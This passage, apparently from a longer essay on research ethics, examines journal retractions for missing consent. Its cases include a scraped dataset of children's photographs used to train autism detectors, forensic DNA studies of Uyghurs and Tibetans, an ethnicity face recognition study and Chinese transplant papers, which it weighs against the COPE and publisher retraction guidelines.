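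The rule comes close to Beecher's position, and unlike the AMA's code, it has no exception for findings that could save lives. Taken literally, it treats a minor breach like a grave one, so editors still have to use their judgment. The Declaration is not a law and depends on journals to enforce it.

The Declaration of Helsinki normally requires consent for medical research on people or their identifiable data. But an ethics committee may approve research on stored data without consent in exceptional situations where getting it would be impossible or impracticable. The Declaration may not cover a study of political persuasion or face recognition, if it isn't medical research.

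The rule also covers only the decision to publish. It does not address whether scientists should cite an unethical study, whether regulators should rely on one, or whether journals should retract a published paper when they learn that consent was missing.

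## The autism face dataset and the Xinjiang papers: retraction for lack of consent

Since November 2025, publishers have retracted dozens of papers that used a collection of children's photographs to train software to detect autism. Nobody had confirmed the children's diagnoses or documented their families' consent. Journals had already spent years handling complaints about research on Uyghurs and other minorities in China. The measurements in many of those papers may be accurate, and their authors often stated that participants had signed consent forms. Those papers are therefore a better test of whether missing consent alone is enough for a retraction.

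### Photographs from autism websites

In 2019 Gerald Piosenka, a retired engineer, downloaded photographs of children from "websites devoted to the subject of autism" and put them on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning datasets. The collection had more than 2,900 pictures, half labelled autistic and half not, according to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*. The comparison pictures came from across the internet.

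When a Kaggle user raised privacy concerns, Piosenka replied that all the images were publicly available. He also asked how anyone could be more ethical than to "foster early detection and treatment of Autism in children".

The OkCupid students had also argued that their data were already public, but they had scraped profiles that adults wrote about themselves. A parent who posts a child's picture on an autism website may want to encourage other families, and the child may have had no say. A US ethics board might still have exempted a study of these pictures because they were on open websites.

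Piosenka's appeal to early detection depends on whether the dataset could help detect autism. Dorothy Bishop, an emeritus professor of developmental neuropsychology at Oxford, told The Transmitter that nobody could confirm the labels without identifying each child. The children's expressions and the camera angles also varied, which would hide any real differences between the groups. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, considers the link between faces and autism a valid subject of study, because a fetus's face and brain develop at around the same time. But studying it requires a large set of carefully controlled photographs, given with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis. She and Bishop say that facial features cannot be used for diagnosis.

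One of the retracted papers reported 91% accuracy. But a model could score well on these pictures without learning anything about autism, because the two groups of pictures came from different sources and might differ in lighting, cropping or image quality. Testing the model on held-out pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem, since any such differences would appear there too.

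Even if the 91% accuracy were real, the software would be poor for screening. If 30 in every 1,000 children were autistic and the software classified 91% of each group correctly, it would flag about 27 children who were autistic and 87 who were not.

### Why Springer Nature retracted 38 works

The publisher Springer Nature learned of the dataset in late 2025 through separate investigations into two papers. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse, had reported one of them for "tortured phrases", odd substitutes for standard terms that can indicate machine-generated text. The publisher then searched its catalogue and decided to retract 38 papers, conference proceedings and book chapters. It had done so by March 2026, according to *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health). It planned to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the retraction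 note and details such as the title and authors.

In one retraction notice, the editor cited "ethical concerns and the reliance on unverifiable data". The ethical concerns were that nobody had documented ethical oversight or consent from the children or their parents. The data were unverifiable because the pictures came from the internet without clinical histories. Two of the paper's authors said the authors disagreed with the retraction.

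Unreliable labels would have been reason enough to retract these papers even if every family had consented. In June 2026, editors retracted another paper because nobody could confirm where its two public datasets, on stroke and diabetes, had come from. The part of the notice quoted in Smut Clyde's polemical blog post, *Burt! This bloke won't Kaggle!* (2026), discusses reliability but not consent. The autism retractions therefore do not show whether Springer Nature would have retracted papers that reported accurate results from the same photographs.

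The lack of consent better explains why the publisher removed the text. Under Springer Nature's *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising*, a retracted article normally stays online with a label. But the publisher may remove content that infringes someone's privacy or another legal right, or that could pose an immediate and serious health risk if people acted on it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors says in *Scientific Misconduct* that retracted articles should remain public.

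Removing a paper that reprints the children's faces makes sense. But Springer Nature's *Editorial policies* also allow editors to obscure identifiable data, so the publisher could have blacked out the pictures and kept the text. Readers could then have seen what the authors claimed about diagnosis and consent, and what the reviewers had missed.

### Other publishers and the same photographs

The Transmitter found at least 90 publications that cited a version of the dataset. Of these, 25 were in journals published by IEEE, a large engineering society. Other publishers have responded differently:

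| Publisher | Action |
|---|---|
| IEEE | Expressions of concern on 25 articles by March 2026 |
| PLOS | Retracted and removed two papers in December 2025 |
| Wiley | Retracted two papers in 2023 during an unrelated investigation |
| Elsevier | Expression of concern on a paper in *Heliyon* in April 2026 |

Becker's Behavioral Health reports IEEE's response, and Smut Clyde gives the details for PLOS and *Heliyon*. The news site Medical Brief counted a third Wiley paper that the publisher had not retracted, and dozens of papers elsewhere with no notice.

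An expression of concern is reasonable while an editor checks how far a paper's results depend on the photographs. It is hard to defend as a permanent response to a paper whose only data were those photographs, because the evidence against the dataset is the same whoever published the paper.

### When an ethical failing is enough

Many journals follow guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE's *Retraction Guidelines* (2019) listed "it reports unethical research" as a ground for retraction, separate from unreliable findings. The current version, *Retraction guidelines* (2025), describes retraction as a way to alert readers to work they cannot rely on, and "not to punish the authors". But unethical research is still a ground for retraction, and Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* lists it with plagiarism and other misconduct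 for which editors need clear evidence.

An accurate study done without consent therefore meets one of COPE's criteria for retraction but doesn't fit well with the purpose COPE gives for it. Springer Nature's rules have the same problem. The publisher says it bases retractions on reliability and on whether the editor still has confidence in the work. But its *Editorial policies* also require explicit consent, obtained without coercion, for clinical, biomedical and biometric data, and editors may demand documentary evidence.

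This gives editors an incentive to describe an ethical problem as a loss of confidence in the results. If lack of consent was the only reason for a retraction, editors should say so in the notice. Otherwise, later researchers will not know whether the measurements are wrong.

Applied to missing consent, the guidance leads to roughly these decisions:

| Response | General ground | Suitable case |
|---|---|---|
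| Correction | A small error that leaves the conclusions intact and involves no misconduct | People agreed to the study, but the paper published details they had not agreed to release |
| Expression of concern | Serious and credible concerns, but inconclusive evidence | The authors cannot produce consent forms, or the forms contradict the paper |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable findings or misconduct, including unethical research | The researchers needed consent or ethics approval and did not get it |
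| Removal | Infringement of privacy or another legal right, or a serious health risk | The article itself exposes identifiable people |

An expression of concern can be temporary or permanent. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE recommends one if an investigation will take several months, and editors should not delay a retraction to wait for a university's verdict.

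### DNA from Uyghurs and Tibetans

Yves Moreau, a bioinformatician at the University of Leuven in Belgium, has led the campaign against the Chinese papers. In 2016 he learned that authorities in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, were building a DNA database as part of passport registration. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Signs of forced consent*, he then found that more than a fifth of the published research on forensic population genetics in China from 2011 to 2018 focused on Uyghurs, who are less than 1% of China's population.

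These studies record how common particular DNA patterns are in different ethnic groups. Police can use the results to match suspects with samples or to estimate a person's ethnicity. Some researchers also tried to predict a face from DNA, a method called phenotyping, using samples from Uyghur men in the Xinjiang city of Tumxuk. *DNA Phenotyping Experiment on Uighurs Raises Ethical Questions About Informed Consent* (Brown, 2019) discusses that work.

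By 2024, journals had retracted 30 papers because of Moreau's work. He and his group had raised concerns about more than a hundred, and at least 70 of these had been under investigation for over two years.

The clearest case is a study of Chinese ethnic minorities that was retracted in 2020. Its corresponding author, Yi Ye, admitted that the team had no approval from its institution's ethics committee, although the paper said it did. The retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Study of China's ethnic minorities retracted* (2020), cites failure to meet the journal's ethical standards. It does not dispute the results, so the ethical failing alone was enough for retraction.

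In February 2024, the Wiley journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* retracted 18 articles after finding inconsistencies between the consent documents and the research. Dhundup, writing for the Tibetan news site Phayul, describes two of them, one based on blood from 120 people in Lhasa and the other on blood from 340 Uyghurs in Kashgar. The Lhasa paper claimed written consent from everyone and approval from Fudan University. The journal took more than two years to decide, and eight scientists had resigned in protest in 2021.

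*PLOS ONE* took only three months to retract a 2022 study of blood from hundreds of Tibetans, after the authors' documents did not settle the journal's doubts about consent or ethics approval.

*Human Genetics*, a Springer Nature journal, retracted a much larger study in December 2021. The study used DNA from nearly 38,000 men across China, and the editors doubted the consent process. The Intercept's *Journal Retracts Paper Based on DNA of Vulnerable Chinese Minorities* (2021) reports that at least nine of the 30 co-authors worked at police departments or academies. Moreau thinks police probably collected some of the samples, because researchers often offer co-authorship in return for samples. Three authors, including both lead authors, agreed to the retraction.

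Some publishers kept papers that Moreau had challenged. MDPI found no ethical flaws in seven articles in its journal *Genes*, though in 2021 it introduced extra checks for studies of vulnerable groups. Springer Nature kept a 2018 paper on 1,842 people from four ethnic groups but removed the participants' anonymised data in 2022 because consent was missing. Removing the data was enough only if the participants had agreed to the study itself, since being studied without consent is a more serious problem than having data released without it.

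Dennis McNevin, a co-author of the 2018 paper, defended police involvement as "not unusual" in this kind of research. He has a point, since forensic genetics exists largely to help police. But people in Xinjiang may find it much harder to refuse a police officer who asks for a blood sample than people in Sydney, where McNevin works.

Publishers also have some excuse for investigating slowly, but not for leaving readers without a warning for years. Springer Nature was investigating 50 papers in 2021 and had put notes on 29 others, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s genetic profiling research faces pushback from academic journals over ethics concerns*. The publisher's staff had to assess technical documents in Chinese and contact people at several organisations.

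### Photographs of 300 students

Journals have been less decisive about a face recognition study, *Facial feature discovery for ethnicity recognition* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which built a dataset of Uyghur, Tibetan and Korean faces. The researchers took more than 7,000 photographs of 300 students at Dalian Minzu University in north-eastern China, Coda Story reports, and found that a T-shaped area of the face was useful for predicting ethnicity. The team suggested border control and public security as uses for face recognition.

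One co-author, Wanquan Liu, worked at Curtin University in Australia. The university investigated and concluded that "ethics approval should have been sought by the academic", according to the Reuters journalist Needham. Curtin asked Wiley to retract the paper.

Wiley had issued an expression of concern in 2020 and updated it in March 2024. The update, *Correction to “Expression of Concern”* (2024), concerns the date of the photographs and a reused figure. The authors had said they collected the data in 2014, but pictures from the same dataset had apparently appeared in a 2010 paper. The authors gave no further information to resolve the contradiction.

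Wiley's notice does not mention ethics approval, although Curtin, an author's own university, had said it was missing. Readers of the notice would think the main problem was a wrong date. Curtin's finding does not prove that the students refused or did not know what the pictures were for, but a journal retracted Yi Ye's study for much the same failing.

### What a signature is worth under coercion

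A signed form is evidence of consent only if the person could safely have refused. In 2021 the *International Journal of Legal Medicine* retracted a study that used DNA from 689 Uyghur men to predict height. The authors had reported that all the men gave written consent and that an ethics committee at the Ministry of Public Security's forensic institute approved the study (quoted in For Better Science, 2021). That ministry oversees China's police, so the committee was part of the organisation whose use of DNA it should have questioned.

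The Intercept reports that the authorities had interned Uyghurs in camps and collected DNA from nearly everyone in Xinjiang and Tibet. A Uyghur man might reasonably have feared that refusing a researcher with police connections would count against him. He could hardly complain to a foreign journal afterwards, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence that participants consented. European regulators have a similar concern about consent from prisoners.

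Some Uyghurs can consent to some research. Someone with a rare disease may want doctors to study it, and excluding all Uyghurs would deny them that choice. The pressure to take part depends on who asked, when and where. Editors therefore need to know who recruited the participants, whether police were present and who would receive the data. They also need to know whether anyone refused, because it should worry them if hundreds of people were asked and none did.

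Even when freely given, one person's consent cannot cover the others whom the data describe, as with the private messages used for Lee Luda. The 38,000 men's profiles describe the Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, so police can use profiles from some of the men in a population to build family trees covering many more. Moreau argues that journals should also refuse "research clearly linked to serious harm", whether or not the participants consented.

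### Which argument explains each decision?

The autism papers were retracted mainly because their results were too poor to rely on, which was also Berger's objection to the Dachau data. Respect for the people in the data better explains why the text was removed. Beecher's argument against rewarding abuse explains much less, because Piosenka was not seeking a publication and most of the authors who lost papers had not collected the photographs.

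His argument fits the Chinese papers much better, because their authors collected the samples or worked with those who did, and academics among them needed publications. The argument is weaker for the police, who can use the DNA without publishing anything.

The argument from complicity is stronger when a publisher has a continuing relationship with the institution concerned. Oxford University Press decided to stop publishing *Forensic Sciences Research* after its 2025 volume, following concerns that included the collection of Uyghur DNA. Cherwell's *Oxford University Press ceases publication of Chinese-owned journal following ethical concerns* (2025) notes that the journal belongs to an academy under China's Ministry of Justice. The publisher could end the arrangement without proving that any one paper was unethical, but doing so also affected authors whose work had nothing to do with Uyghurs.

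Retraction for lack of consent is harder to judge in transplant research, because the results might help patients. In 2019, researchers called for the retraction of more than 400 papers that did not report whether organ donors in China had consented, amid suspicion that some organs came from executed prisoners. By October 2025, journals had retracted 44 of 445, according to Retraction Watch's *Despite new retractions, suspect organ transplant papers remain in the literature* (2025). At least 17 others still had expressions of concern from 2019 or 2020. The possible benefit to patients might justify consulting the results, but it does not justify leaving readers unaware that the organs may have come from executed prisoners.

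### Authors who reused the data in good faith

The *Heliyon* paper used a copy of Piosenka's autism dataset that another Kaggle user had expanded to 3,374 images. Its authors said they had not known about the concerns over the photographs. Kaggle had taken down Piosenka's original by May 2022, but he put the files on Google Drive, and copies stayed on Kaggle until after The Transmitter asked about them.

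Researchers who used the dataset in good faith can defend themselves against blame, but their good faith does not make the labels reliable. If retraction is meant to correct the literature, innocent authors have to accept it too. Retraction can still damage a career, particularly a junior researcher's, so editors should state in the notice who collected the data and whether they found any misconduct by the authors.

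Some authors could also keep part of their work. When papers are retracted in a batch over mass fraud, COPE suggests that editors offer a new review to authors who weren't involved in the fraud. Journals could also offer one when a paper has separate results from a sound dataset. A new review might not save the *Heliyon* paper. It also used answers to a behavioural questionnaire, but Smut Clyde points out that the questionnaire data included no children without autism for comparison.

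Authors could have found the problem themselves. Piosenka's description named autism websites as his source, and Bishop saw the problem as soon as she downloaded the files. Smut Clyde suspects that many of the papers came from paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, in which case the question of good faith does not arise. Tim Kersjes, Springer Nature's head of research integrity, expects editors and reviewers to catch such problems, but they missed them in 38 of the company's own publications. He says awareness of ethics and privacy may be lower in computer science than in psychiatry or paediatrics.

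### Later papers, databases and models

More than two dozen papers had used the findings of the *Human Genetics* study by the time the journal retracted it. Their conclusions may still be right, because a DNA profile taken without consent can be accurate. COPE's grounds for retraction include reviews and meta-analyses whose conclusions depend on retracted work, since false measurements in the original would put those conclusions in doubt too. Retracting all of the later papers would punish authors who had no reason to doubt the consent, but doing nothing would let the men's data spread further. A notice on each paper that links to the retraction would at least tell readers where the data came from. Journals could reserve retraction for papers whose authors knew of the problem or republished the profiles.

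The men's anonymised profiles also stayed in a German database that police around the world use and anyone could search online. They made up roughly an eighth of the about 300,000 profiles it held in 2021. In 2023, advisers to the International Society for Forensic Genetics suggested that databases remove records case by case if there is a high chance that consent was missing. Removal leaves minorities less well represented, which could make a DNA pattern look rarer than it is and a match with a suspect seem more convincing. Collecting new samples with proper consent would be a better solution than keeping the old ones.

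A retraction has even less effect on trained models. As with the Duke footage, anyone who has already downloaded the children's photographs can keep using them, and a journal cannot recall software trained on them. A DNA profile taken under pressure may still give a correct match, but an autism detector trained on these photographs could be wrong, frightening the parents of a child who isn't autistic or leading other parents not to see a doctor. Publishers could reduce that risk by asking authors whether they have released a model and asking the hosting site to display the retraction beside the download.
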